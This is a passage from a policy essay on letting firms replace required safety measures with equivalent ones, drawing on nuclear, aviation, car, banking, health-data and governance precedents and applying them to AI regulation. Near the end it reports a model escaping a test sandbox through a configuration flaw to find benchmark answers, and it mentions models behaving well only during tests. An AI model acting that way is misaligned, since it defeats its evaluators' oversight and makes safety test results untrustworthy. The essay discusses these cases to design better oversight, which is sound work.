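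The Cirrus SR20, a small propeller plane certified in 1998, is a well-known case. The rules required such a plane to recover from a one-turn spin within one further turn. Cirrus instead gave it a wing that resists entering a spin and a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground. The argument was that many accidental spins begin too close to the ground for recovery, so preventing them would save more lives. The FAA accepted the wing and parachute as equivalent to the required spin recovery.

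The early record was disappointing. In 2012 the magazine *Aviation Consumer* put the fatal accident rate of the SR20 and the larger SR22 at about 1.6 per 100,000 flying hours, compared with about 1.2 for American non-airline flying as a whole. The rate fell sharply in the following years, after instructors put more emphasis on using the parachute early. These figures cover all kinds of accident, so they can't show whether the FAA was right about spins, but they suggest that the safety of the replacement depended on pilots' habits, which testing the parachute alone would not have measured.

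Carmakers can ask NHTSA, the American road safety agency, for a temporary exemption from a safety standard on four grounds. A small manufacturer can plead economic hardship. Any manufacturer can argue that the exemption would help it develop a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard, that it would make a low-emission vehicle easier to develop without unreasonably lowering safety, or that the vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as vehicles that comply. On the last three grounds, the exemption lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months.

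In February 2020 the delivery company Nuro became the first to get such an exemption for a self-driving vehicle, about 16 months after applying. Its R2 carried only goods, so NHTSA agreed that it could do without mirrors, a conventional windscreen and a rear-view camera display. NHTSA based its decision on the purpose of each requirement. Mirrors, for example, help a human driver to see, and the R2 had no driver. Nuro applied on the low-emission ground, so it did not have to prove equal safety. NHTSA required it to report on how the vehicles performed.

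Other applicants fared worse. General Motors applied in February 2022 for an exemption for the Origin, a passenger vehicle without a steering wheel, and withdrew the petition in October 2024 before NHTSA had decided. In June 2025 NHTSA promised to decide applications within months instead of years. That August it let Amazon's Zoox demonstrate robotaxis without manual controls, but under a separate programme for research and demonstrations that did not cover full commercial service.

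The cap on vehicles protects the public from a mistaken approval, but it also limits the evidence about their safety. Suppose a company runs 2,500 cars for 50,000 miles each in a year, or 125 million miles. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so cars as dangerous as average would be involved in about 1.5 deaths, with a 22 percent chance of none. A year without deaths would therefore not prove equal safety, though data on minor crashes would accumulate faster.

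The payment-card industry has gone furthest in building substitution into its security standard, which applies to companies that store or process card data. Since version 4.0, published in 2022, most requirements have a stated objective that a company can meet in its own way under the "customised approach". For example, the standard requires passwords of at least 12 characters, and the objective is that attackers cannot find a password by making many guesses.

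A company that uses the customised approach has to describe its control, analyse the risk, show that the control protects at least as well as the original requirement, and test and monitor the control. An outside assessor then designs tests specifically for that control, and an assessor who helped to build it isn't allowed to test it. Companies that assess themselves, as many small merchants do, can't use this route unless they bring in a qualified assessor.

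Some requirements allow no customisation. A merchant may not keep a card's security code after the bank has authorised a payment, however well it protects the code. The risk analysis is also compulsory, which makes sense because the assessor needs it to judge everything else. There seem to be no public figures on how many companies use the customised approach or how often assessors reject a control.

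| Scheme | What the firm must show | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear codes | Acceptable safety, or hardship without enough benefit | The NRC, before use | Approval covers only the proposed change |
| Aircraft | Other features make up for the missed provision | The FAA, before certification | Each design needs its own finding |
| Cars | Depends on the ground, sometimes equal safety | NHTSA, before sale | Usually 2,500 vehicles a year for two years |
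| Payment cards | Protection at least equal to the requirement | An assessor, using tailored tests | Some requirements allow no substitute |

### Whether AI developers could prove equal safety

AI developers could fairly easily use the payment-card method for safeguards whose failures are common enough to count. Yuan and colleagues' comparison of safe-completion and refusal training is a good example to follow, because the two versions differed only in the safety method. To make such a comparison, a developer has to build the version it doesn't want, but it can often do this with a smaller model.

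Showing that a substitute is as safe as the required measure is easier than proving that a model is safe outright. If the model faces the same requests with either measure, the developer doesn't need to know how many there will be, because doubling the number doubles both risks and doesn't change which is greater.

Proving that a replacement is as safe as a required safeguard is harder when nobody has measured the required safeguard's failure rate. Suppose a required filter misses 1 percent of attacks, the replacement is exactly as good, and the regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the replacement's failure rate is at most half a percentage point higher. If the required filter's failure rate were already known, the developer would need about 2,450 test attacks on the replacement to have an 80 percent chance of proving this. If it were unknown, the developer would have to test both filters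 on about 4,900 attacks each, four times as many tests in total. For filters that miss one attack in 10,000, with the margin reduced in proportion, the developer would need nearly 500,000 attacks on each.

Automated testing can produce numbers like these, but it can't show how much harm each failure would do. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 900 borderline requests and 100 openly malicious ones a day.

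| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to borderline requests | 5 percent | 4 percent |
| Harm from each | 2 | 1 |
| Unsafe answers to malicious requests | 2 percent | 3 percent |
| Harm from each | *h* | *h* |
| Total daily harm | 90 + 2*h* | 36 + 3*h* |

Safe-completion training is safer if *h* is below 54 and more dangerous if *h* is above 54. Two honest experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the training is as safe as the required measure, because one worries more than the other about a rare user who wants to build a weapon.

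If a required measure prevents almost no harm, a replacement that also prevents almost none will pass a test of equal safety. A regulator can avoid this by adding an absolute test, as the NRC does when it asks whether safety is acceptable. But the nuclear industry has numerical limits on radiation doses and benchmarks for changes in accident risk, whereas the bodies writing European AI standards were reluctant to set comparable thresholds.

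A developer could present the proof as a safety case. Its main claim would be that, for a stated use, the system is at least as safe with the replacement as with the full bundle. To support this claim, the developer would argue that it understands the requirement's purpose, that the replacement serves that purpose at least as well, that no other safeguard depended on the old measure, and that it would notice a failure in time to switch back. Each argument would have its own evidence, so a regulator could see which ones were weak.

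Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, doubt that safety cases for frontier AI are good enough for this purpose yet. They compare the AI literature with long practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and find that AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release. Engineers in those industries start the safety case during design and revise it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine's safety depends on decisions made throughout its development, and passing the final tests is only part of the evidence.

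Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the reasoning. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports the claim. An equivalence case could easily have the same gap if it presented two similar test scores without explaining why they show that the two measures are equally safe in use. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made. A developer that has invested in a new safeguard has an incentive to write that kind of document.

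These criticisms concern how researchers have built AI safety cases so far. Better practice could answer most of them, but it would not help much with safeguards against rare or unprecedented events, such as a foreign state stealing the weights or a model deliberately behaving well only during tests. Developers can run exercises, but they have no reliable failure rate for either the required measure or its replacement, so a regulator would have to decide mainly on the strength of the argument. The regulator could reasonably require the developer to keep the old measure too, where the two are compatible.

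Where they aren't, a regulator could copy the cap on exempt cars by first allowing the replacement for a limited number of customers. This would work for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies if the replacement fails.

### Do equivalence tests favour established firms?

An equivalence test compares a new measure with an old one, so it suits designs that resemble those regulators already know. In nuclear regulation, for example, the ASME codes in the NRC's rules apply to water-cooled reactors, and the July proposal would change some language that assumes such a reactor. The draft guide on source terms does not endorse source terms for some newer fuel concepts because data are limited. A new design may be safer but lack the decades of operating records that would prove it.

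Established firms can also share the cost of proving equal safety. Owners of similar reactors jointly paid for an analysis of vessel inspections, then reused it at one plant after another. A company with a single unusual reactor would have to pay for the whole analysis itself. Project XL's application costs similarly favoured large companies.

Cirrus and Nuro were both young companies with unusual designs, so the procedures don't exclude newcomers. But successful applicants are easy to find, while nobody records the designs that firms abandoned because proof looked too expensive. The nine-year wait for adaptive headlights, which large carmakers wanted, suggests that an unfamiliar design can be delayed no matter who proposes it.

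The best reply to the objection is that an approved alternative can become an accepted method for everyone. ASME publishes "code cases", which set out alternatives to the text of its codes. Once the NRC has reviewed a code case and listed it in a regulatory guide, operators can use it without making their own request, subject to any conditions the NRC attaches. The NRC adopted a new guide for code cases that need no conditions, effective January 2026 (NRC, 2025). Code cases matter because the main regulation lags behind ASME's codes. The NRC proposed adopting the 2023 edition only in February 2026, and the latest edition in force that July was still the 2021 edition.

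Other regulators have done something similar. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that authorities approving automated vehicles may turn a successful alternative into a further "acceptable means of compliance", a recognised but optional way to meet the rules. In 2022 NHTSA amended its crash protection standards to allow for vehicles without steering wheels. The FAA's 2017 rules for small aircraft replaced many detailed design requirements with broader objectives, partly so that makers of unusual designs would need fewer individual findings.

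When a safeguard is accepted for general use, developers who didn't pay to prove it equivalent also benefit. Suppose the proof costs $3 million and using the safeguard saves each of ten developers $2 million. No developer would pay for the proof on its own, although together they would gain $17 million. If rivals can use the result for free, each has a reason to wait for somebody else to apply. Developers could share the cost, as the reactor owners did, or the regulator could make later users repay part of it.

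Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards because a safety case is supposed to fit a particular system and change with it. Their objection is especially relevant to AI, where a training method that makes one model safer may do less for a larger one. A regulator could list a replacement as an accepted method and still require each developer to repeat the main comparison on its own model. For safe-completion training, that would mean rerunning established tests, which takes far less work than inventing them.

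## How firms misuse the freedom to choose

A firm that asks to replace a required safeguard may have found a better one, or it may just want to save money. The regulator often can't tell which, because the firm knows far more about its own costs and risks. A firm that is free to choose can adopt the cheap standards and replace the expensive ones, whether or not the replacements are as safe.

This is a problem even if the regulator reviews every proposal. Suppose developers have thought of 100 possible replacements for required safeguards. Half are safer than the measures they would replace and half are cheaper, but few are both.

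| | Cheaper | More expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 15 | 35 |
| Less safe | 35 | 15 |

Developers who look only at costs will propose the 50 cheaper replacements. If the regulator judges 80 percent of proposals correctly, it will approve 12 of the 15 safer ones and 7 of the 35 less safe ones, so 37 percent of its approvals will reduce safety. If developers proposed all 100 replacements, the regulator would, with the same accuracy, approve 40 safer ones and 10 less safe ones, so only 20 percent of its approvals would reduce safety.

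These developers also never propose the 35 replacements that are safer but more expensive. Freedom to choose won't lead them to propose those unless they bear enough of the risk themselves. Still, wanting to save money isn't proof of bad faith, since 15 of the replacements are both cheaper and safer.

A firm can also understate its own risks, or pick a lenient verifier if it is allowed to choose one. The best evidence comes from banking, where enough loans go bad for researchers to compare banks' risk estimates with actual defaults.

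### Banks that estimate their own risks

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The international Basel II agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, gave banks two ways to calculate how much capital they need. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating requires capital of 8 percent of its value. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimates the chance that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a capital requirement. Safe loans then need less capital than risky ones, which is mostly not the case under the standard approach.

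A bank could exploit this choice even if all its estimates were accurate. Suppose it has two groups of loans worth €100 million each. The standard approach requires €8 million of capital for each group, or €16 million in total. Accurate models would require €4 million for the safer group and €12 million for the riskier one, which is also €16 million. If the bank could choose an approach for each group, it would use its model for the safer group and the standard approach for the riskier one. It would then need only €12 million, a quarter less, for the same loans.

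Under Basel II, a bank that used models for some of its lending was therefore expected to extend them to the rest. In Germany, the bank had to give its supervisor a plan for moving all its loan portfolios to the new approach, normally within five years. The supervisor approved each model separately, after the bank had used it internally for at least three years. Once a portfolio had moved, it had to stay, and the bank couldn't add or remove individual loans. The few exceptions included loans to governments and business lines that the bank was closing. EU law also required supervisors to make sure banks didn't use the gradual introduction selectively to lower their capital.

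A bank therefore had to adopt a method across almost the whole bank. This rule addressed the problem of banks choosing between two accurate methods, but it assumed that their estimates would be accurate.

### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the transition period to test that assumption. To get a model approved, a bank had to report its default estimates for portfolios that had not yet moved to the model-based approach. Those estimates had no effect on its capital requirements, so the bank had no financial reason to keep them low. The paper could therefore compare them with the estimates that did determine the same banks' capital requirements.

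The data come from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million and cover 2008 to 2012. The 45 banks that adopted models had about 238,000 yearly observations of loans under the model-based approach and 59,000 of loans still under the standard approach.

| | Model-based approach | Standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 1.76 percent | 2.62 percent |
| Actual default rate | 2.59 percent | 2.17 percent |
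| Average interest rate | 8.8 percent | 7.9 percent |

The banks predicted too few defaults where the estimates determined capital and slightly too many where they didn't. This held every year, except that in 2008 the predictions for loans under the standard approach were about right.

The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and his colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks. Both banks were estimating the same chance of default, because a German company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. For the same company in the same year, a bank's estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower if it affected the bank's capital. The order in which portfolios moved is unlikely to explain this, because banks had to start with their best-performing models.

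Banks also understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimated risk of a very safe loan greatly reduces the capital requirement. Behn and colleagues sorted the model-based loans into four equal groups by predicted default rate and calculated the capital needed for every €100 of unsecured lending.

| Predicted default rate | Actual rate divided by predicted rate | Capital required, using predictions | Capital required, using actual defaults |
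|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 percent | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1 percent | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1 percent | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Part of this pattern may be a statistical effect. Imprecise estimates tend to be too low for the loans rated safest, because some of those loans were rated safe by mistake. But imprecision alone would also make the estimates too high for the loans rated riskiest, and those were too low as well. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed about €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, more capital for these loans in total.

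Banks with less spare capital gave lower risk estimates for the same borrower than banks with more, and so did banks that relied more on interest income. Both results fit the theory that banks understated risks to save capital. The largest banks understated default risk less than the others, which fits the theory less well, but they may have had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

The problem was concentrated in new lending. By 2009, the banks' estimates for loans made in the year after the reform had understated defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than their estimates for loans made in the year before it. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. The banks don't seem to have marked down the risk of existing loans, since their estimates for those loans didn't change significantly when they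 moved to the new approach. Supervisors would probably have noticed such a markdown.

The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud, and the banks may have underestimated the risk by mistake. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one that most underestimates the risk may offer the best terms and win the loan. The higher interest rates on model-based loans suggest that banks knew the loans were risky, but this evidence is weaker than the default figures. The researchers had to reconstruct interest rates for a small part of the sample, and a bank may charge more for reasons other than default risk.

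The comparison is good evidence that firms' risk estimates become less reliable when a low estimate saves them money. It doesn't show that Germany would have been better off without models, because the researchers didn't weigh the shortage of capital against benefits such as extra lending. It also gives only limited support to all-or-nothing rules, because these banks had to move nearly all their lending to models and still underestimated their risks. Such rules can stop a bank from using models only where they help it, but they can't ensure that the models estimate risk accurately.

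### From the whole bank to the asset class

Bank regulators responded by checking models more closely and limiting how much capital a bank could save with them. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. That year the Basel Committee, which writes the international agreements, completed the Basel III reforms. These raised the minimum default rate a bank may assume and gave it less freedom in making estimates. They also introduced an "output floor", under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give.

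Under the same reforms, a bank that uses models for one asset class, such as company loans, no longer has to extend them to all the others, though it is still expected to use them throughout that class. The EU has applied this change since January 2025. The committee had also banned models for some assets, such as shares, so banks could no longer use them for everything anyway.

The smaller unit again gives banks some room to choose the more favourable method. If the two groups of loans in the earlier example belong to the same asset class, the bank must use its models for both and needs €16 million of capital. If one group consists of mortgages and the other of company loans, it can use a model for only the safer group and needs €12 million. The output floor wouldn't prevent this, because it would be €11.6 million, or 72.5 percent of €16 million. It would limit larger savings, including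 those from underestimating risk, which the old rule on partial adoption did not limit.

### Addressable safeguards for health data

American health-data rules let organisations replace some safeguards without asking anyone first. The Security Rule, issued in 2003 under the health privacy law HIPAA, applies to hospitals, insurers and many of their contractors. It labels some detailed safeguards "required", such as giving each user a unique identity, and others "addressable", such as encrypting stored records.

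An organisation must assess whether an addressable safeguard is reasonable and appropriate for it, and may consider cost. If so, the organisation must adopt the safeguard. Otherwise, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent alternative, if one is reasonable and appropriate. For example, a small clinic whose old scanner can't encrypt files might keep it in a locked room and off the internet.

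This is a sensible way to accommodate unusual equipment, but it depends heavily on the organisation's honesty. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) doesn't approve the alternative in advance and usually sees the written reasons only if it investigates a complaint or a breach. An organisation that skips encryption to save money can therefore go years before anyone questions its reasons.

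In January 2025 HHS proposed ending the distinction and making almost all the safeguards mandatory. Its *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) cites a sharp rise in large breaches, more hacking and ransomware, and uneven compliance with the existing rule. HHS was also concerned that some organisations treated "addressable" safeguards as optional, which the rule doesn't allow. According to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, the proposal would also expand requirements for encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

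The rise in breaches is weak evidence against addressable safeguards, because attackers have also become more active and capable. In the largest breach, at the payments company Change Healthcare in 2024, attackers got in through a remote-access system that lacked multi-factor authentication and took data on about 190 million people. The breach is a good argument for requiring basic protections, but it resulted from a missing safeguard rather than an alternative that someone had judged equivalent. There seem to be no public figures on how often organisations replace addressable safeguards or how well the replacements work.

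The proposal would probably not block many better safeguards, since an organisation can usually encrypt its records and add any other safeguards it prefers. It also includes narrow exceptions, such as one for older equipment that can't encrypt data. The larger cost would fall on organisations that have to buy protections they don't need.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the rule's expected date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* suggests that HHS may be reconsidering or narrowing the proposal. The distinction remains in force until HHS finishes the rule.

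### Company boards that comply or explain

The best evidence in favour of letting firms depart from a standard comes from British company boards. In 1992 a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury wrote a code of good practice for companies listed on the stock exchange. Under an approach called "comply or explain", a company may ignore a provision, such as the one on appointing a senior independent director, if it tells its shareholders why. No regulator decides whether the reason is good enough. ECGI's *Corporate Governance in the United Kingdom* notes that the system relies on shareholders to challenge companies that don't comply.

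*Essays in Corporate Finance* (Arcot, 2007) includes a study with Valentina Bruno of 245 large non-financial British companies from 1998 to 2004. Arcot and Bruno read the companies' annual reports and scored each company on eight provisions of the code. A company got five points for either complying with a provision or explaining in detail why its circumstances justified a departure. Weaker explanations earned fewer points, down to one for an uninformative statement, and a departure with no explanation earned none.

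Of the 865 annual reports in the sample by companies that had departed from at least one provision, only 55 gave a detailed reason for every departure. Another 442 gave an uninformative reason or no reason for at least one departure.

Arcot and Bruno then compared the scores with the companies' profits in the following year, measured as a return on assets and adjusted for industry. Neither full compliance with the code nor the number of provisions a company ignored significantly predicted profits, but the score that gave credit for explanations did. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher, a typical difference, had returns about 0.7 percentage points higher. The average return was 4.9 percent.

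Companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons did better than all others, including those that fully complied. Among companies with at least one departure, each additional point a company scored for its explanations was associated with a return about 0.2 percentage points higher. At that rate, a company that gave a detailed reason for a single departure would earn about one percentage point more than an otherwise similar company that gave none.

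The study can't establish that the departures caused the higher profits. A well-run company may both earn more and write better reports, although the study controlled for current profits, size and debt. The group with the best explanations was also small, and companies often repeated the same explanation from year to year. The results are still evidence against the idea that compliance is always better, since counting departures alone would have missed the difference between thoughtful and careless ones.

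Profit is also a poor measure of safety, because a company that drops an expensive safeguard may earn more while its product becomes more dangerous to other people.

Companies may feel pressure to follow the code even when they are free to depart from it. The publisher Pearson had no senior independent director because its chairman already had to pass shareholders' complaints on to the other directors. Pearson was satisfied with this arrangement but announced in its 2002 annual report that it would appoint such a director anyway, citing an appetite for more formal procedures. Full compliance among large companies rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2004. Some of these companies may have improved their boards, but others probably complied because it was easier than explaining why they hadn't.

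Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, argue that Britain should abolish both its corporate governance code and "comply or explain", because much of the code is now irrelevant and expectations of compliance and disclosure have grown too much. If they are right about those expectations, the freedom to depart from a standard can lose much of its value even though the rule hasn't changed.

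### The White House commitments

AI companies have had a similar freedom with even less supervision. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, reporting on safety and labeling AI-generated images and sound. Companies that broke a commitment faced no penalty and did not have to explain why they broke it.

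In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how much the 16 companies had done to meet the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own employees. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

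The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92 percent, but half of them got full marks automatically because they didn't make models that produce images or sound. The other half averaged 84 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 scoring zero. The second-lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses.

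These results fit the theory that companies choose the cheap commitments. Every company described what its models could do, which also advertises them, and had joined a government consortium that counted as a forum for sharing information. Far fewer showed that they had paid for strong security, which customers can't see.

Secrecy could explain much of the same pattern. Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments didn't require disclosure. A company may have excellent security and say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Some commitments also made little sense for particular companies, such as protecting model weights at a company that develops few models of its own. Others, such as the promise to "advance privacy", were so vague that the researchers had to decide what counted as fulfilling them.

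The study also doesn't show whether any company replaced a commitment with something safer. A zero for weight security could mean that the company did nothing, secretly did what it promised, or used another method without disclosing it. If the White House had asked companies to comply or explain, researchers could at least have compared their explanations, as Arcot and Bruno did. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar approach for future commitments, with companies reporting after six months on what they did to meet each one.

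### What separates good departures from bad ones

The German banks and the British boards differed in who gained from a departure and who bore the harm if it went wrong. A bank could hold less capital whenever it rated a loan as safer than it was, while depositors and taxpayers carried much of the extra risk. A British company saved little by not naming a senior independent director. Its shareholders bore most of the consequences and could vote against the board if they disliked its reasons.

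Safeguards against catastrophic misuse of AI are more like bank capital. They can be very expensive, and they mostly protect people who are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders. Measures that reduce wrong answers in a paid product are closer to the British case, because customers notice the errors and can leave.

A written explanation is useful only if somebody reads it in time to object. Health organisations have to record their reasons for replacing a safeguard, but nobody may read them until after a breach. British companies publish their explanations every year, which makes it easier to tell good reasons from bad ones, but shareholders evidently tolerated many bad ones.

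It also matters whether anyone can check a firm's claims against what happens later. In Germany, thousands of loans defaulted, which eventually exposed the banks' errors. Even then, supervisors had trouble seeing the pattern because they examined one model at a time, whereas the researchers could compare all 45 banks. Safeguards against rare AI catastrophes may never fail often enough to reveal that developers have been too optimistic.

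A regulator could still borrow the researchers' methods. It could ask several developers to assess the same model, as two banks assessed the same borrower, and question any developer whose methods repeatedly produced the lowest estimate of risk. It could also check whether developers replace expensive standards more often than cheap ones. That pattern would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove misuse, because developers also gain the most from inventing a better measure when the required one is expensive.

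## When selective adoption should be allowed

A procedure for approving substitutes can make the public more or less safe, depending on how many applicants have really found a better safeguard and how often the regulator approves a worse one.

In the earlier invented example, following the bundle cost a developer $10 million and left a residual risk of 30. Its variant cost $8 million and left a risk of 20. With a fee of $1 million and an 80 percent chance of approval, applying was worthwhile. Suppose a second developer has a weak variant that costs only $4 million but leaves a risk of 50. If the regulator refuses it, the developer must spend another $7 million to reach the bundle's level. With a 30 percent chance of wrongful approval, the developer's expected cost in millions is 4 + 1 + 0.7 × 7 = 9.9, just below the bundle's 10, so it applies too.

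The first applicant, which we can call honest, lowers the expected risk by 0.8 × 10 = 8. The weak one raises it by 0.3 × 20 = 6. If *h* is the share of honest applicants, the procedure helps only if

8*h* > 6(1 − *h*)

so *h* has to exceed about 43 percent. Weak applicants need not be lying, since a developer that sincerely overrates its safeguard does the same damage.

More accurate review deters developers of weak variants from applying. If the regulator wrongly approves only 20 percent of weak variants, the weak developer's expected cost rises to 4 + 1 + 0.8 × 7 = 10.6, so it stays with the bundle. Any wrongful approval rate below about 29 percent has the same effect, so the regulator doesn't need to be perfect.

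Demanding more evidence from everyone may not work as well. Suppose this cuts wrongful approvals to 20 percent but also cuts the honest developer's chance of approval to 70 percent. The honest developer's expected cost becomes 8 + 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 10.2, so it stays away as well and nobody uses the procedure. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) finds the same trade-off in a model of drug approval, where each company privately knows how good its drug is and decides whether to pay for a trial. A stricter threshold keeps out ineffective drugs but can also discourage companies with effective ones, especially if the drug would earn little. Raising the fee has the same problem. In the example, a fee above 1.1 deters the weak developer, but one above 1.2 deters the honest developer too.

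Developers are more tempted to apply with a weak variant when more money is at stake. If the bundle cost 11 instead of 10, the weak developer would apply whenever the chance of wrongful approval was above 14 percent. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that a regulator may be overrun if bluffing is profitable. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) considers a case with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one. If the regulator wrongly approves just 5 percent of the ineffective ones, at least half of all approved drugs won't work. The most expensive AI standards therefore need the best reviewers, since a safeguard that delays a launch by months could cost a developer far more than any application fee.

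### Conditions for approving a variant

A developer that wants to replace one safety measure should identify the others that depend on it and change them in the same application. Otherwise, a safeguard that looks better alone can weaken the whole system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI developers, similarly warns against judging a company's overall risk from one component tested in isolation. A regulator could claim that every measure is linked and refuse every request, so it should have to explain how the replacement would affect the other measure, much as nuclear operators trace the effects of a changed accident assumption.

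Some requirements should be impossible to waive. The best candidates are incident reports and outside evaluations, which the EU's code of practice also largely protects, because the regulator needs them to check substitutions for the other requirements. However, a list of protected requirements is itself a small all-or-nothing rule that can become outdated, and legislators will be tempted to add their favourite safeguards to it. The list should therefore be short and specify what the regulator needs to learn rather than how to find it out.

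The developer should prove equivalence before using the variant, because it knows its own system best and regulators find it hard to withdraw a product that millions of people already use. However, this delay leaves the public with the less safe measure in the meantime. For minor changes that it can quickly undo, the developer could notify the regulator and go ahead.

It is also unclear what would count as proof. Feakins and colleagues point out that carmakers have an established safety standard to work from, while frontier AI lacks relevant ones. British law requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a benchmark that doesn't depend on technical standards. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI decisions against human performance more generally. That could work for an AI system that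 does a person's job, but a safeguard against stealing model weights has no human equivalent.

Whoever judges the application should be independent and competent, but these qualities can conflict. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, suspect that most people with the expertise to spot system-wide AI risks work for the major AI providers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between industry and auditing. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Waiting periods make auditors more independent but shrink the pool of qualified people, at least at first. A regulator could partly resolve this conflict by letting company experts explain the evidence while someone else chooses the tests and makes the decision.

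Even a good auditor can be deceived. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and say that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. For now, regulators should be reluctant to approve a variant if being deceived by its developer would be disastrous.

Approvals should be public so that others can criticise them and use what works. If an approval depends on several measures together, other developers should have to copy all of them. American regulators stopped telephone companies from copying single contract terms for the same reason. Publishing the details of a safeguard may help attackers, but the regulator can release a summary and keep the full report confidential.

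An approval should also lapse when the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically once those no longer hold. This suits AI better than a fixed expiry date, because a new model may invalidate a test within weeks, while a rule about who may enter a data centre can remain valid for years. But frequent renewal would discourage applicants. In the example, the honest developer saves only 0.2 by applying, so an expected renewal cost of 0.3 would deter it.

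Finally, someone should be able to detect a mistaken approval and reverse it in time. This is the hardest condition to meet for safeguards against catastrophes, because these safeguards may fail too rarely to expose a mistake. The condition could therefore block substitution where better safeguards would be most valuable. Counting near misses as well as disasters would reveal some mistakes sooner.

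### A better test in place of a prescribed one

Suppose a rule requires every developer to run a particular hacking test before releasing a model, and one developer has a test that is harder to cheat. A required test can fail badly. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot used a configuration flaw to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed test environment. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model was looking for the answers to a benchmark. A score earned by looking up answers doesn't measure how well the model can hack.

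The main difficulty is that safety rules often set a threshold on a test. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows how much the choice of test can matter. A table in IT之家's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists scores for it and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on three tests of exploiting software flaws.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 |
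|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's in-house test | 81.0 | 57.1 |
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 |

Kimi scores higher than the other model on all three tests, but the scores differ widely from test to test. A rule that required extra safeguards above 50 percent would cover both models if it used either of the first two tests, and neither model if it used ExploitGym. The test and its threshold are therefore linked requirements. A developer that replaces the test should run the old and new tests on several models. The regulator should then set a new threshold that still covers every model the old one would have covered, except any that the new test shows to be harmless.

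With that safeguard, a regulator should readily allow the substitution. The developer can usually run both tests for a while, which makes mistakes easier to find, and drop the old one when it no longer adds anything. It should commit to the new test before seeing the results so that it can't try several and report the most flattering one. An outside evaluator should keep some of the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, it should run both tests for longer, because nobody can undo the release if a result turns out to be wrong.

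### Removing dangerous training data in place of safeguards at use

Most developers limit misuse with safeguards that run while people use the model, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns the skills it would teach. Moonshot's October 2026 release of Kimi K3.1 Pro provides unusually good evidence on whether data removal could be an acceptable substitute, although no law made Moonshot choose between the two approaches.

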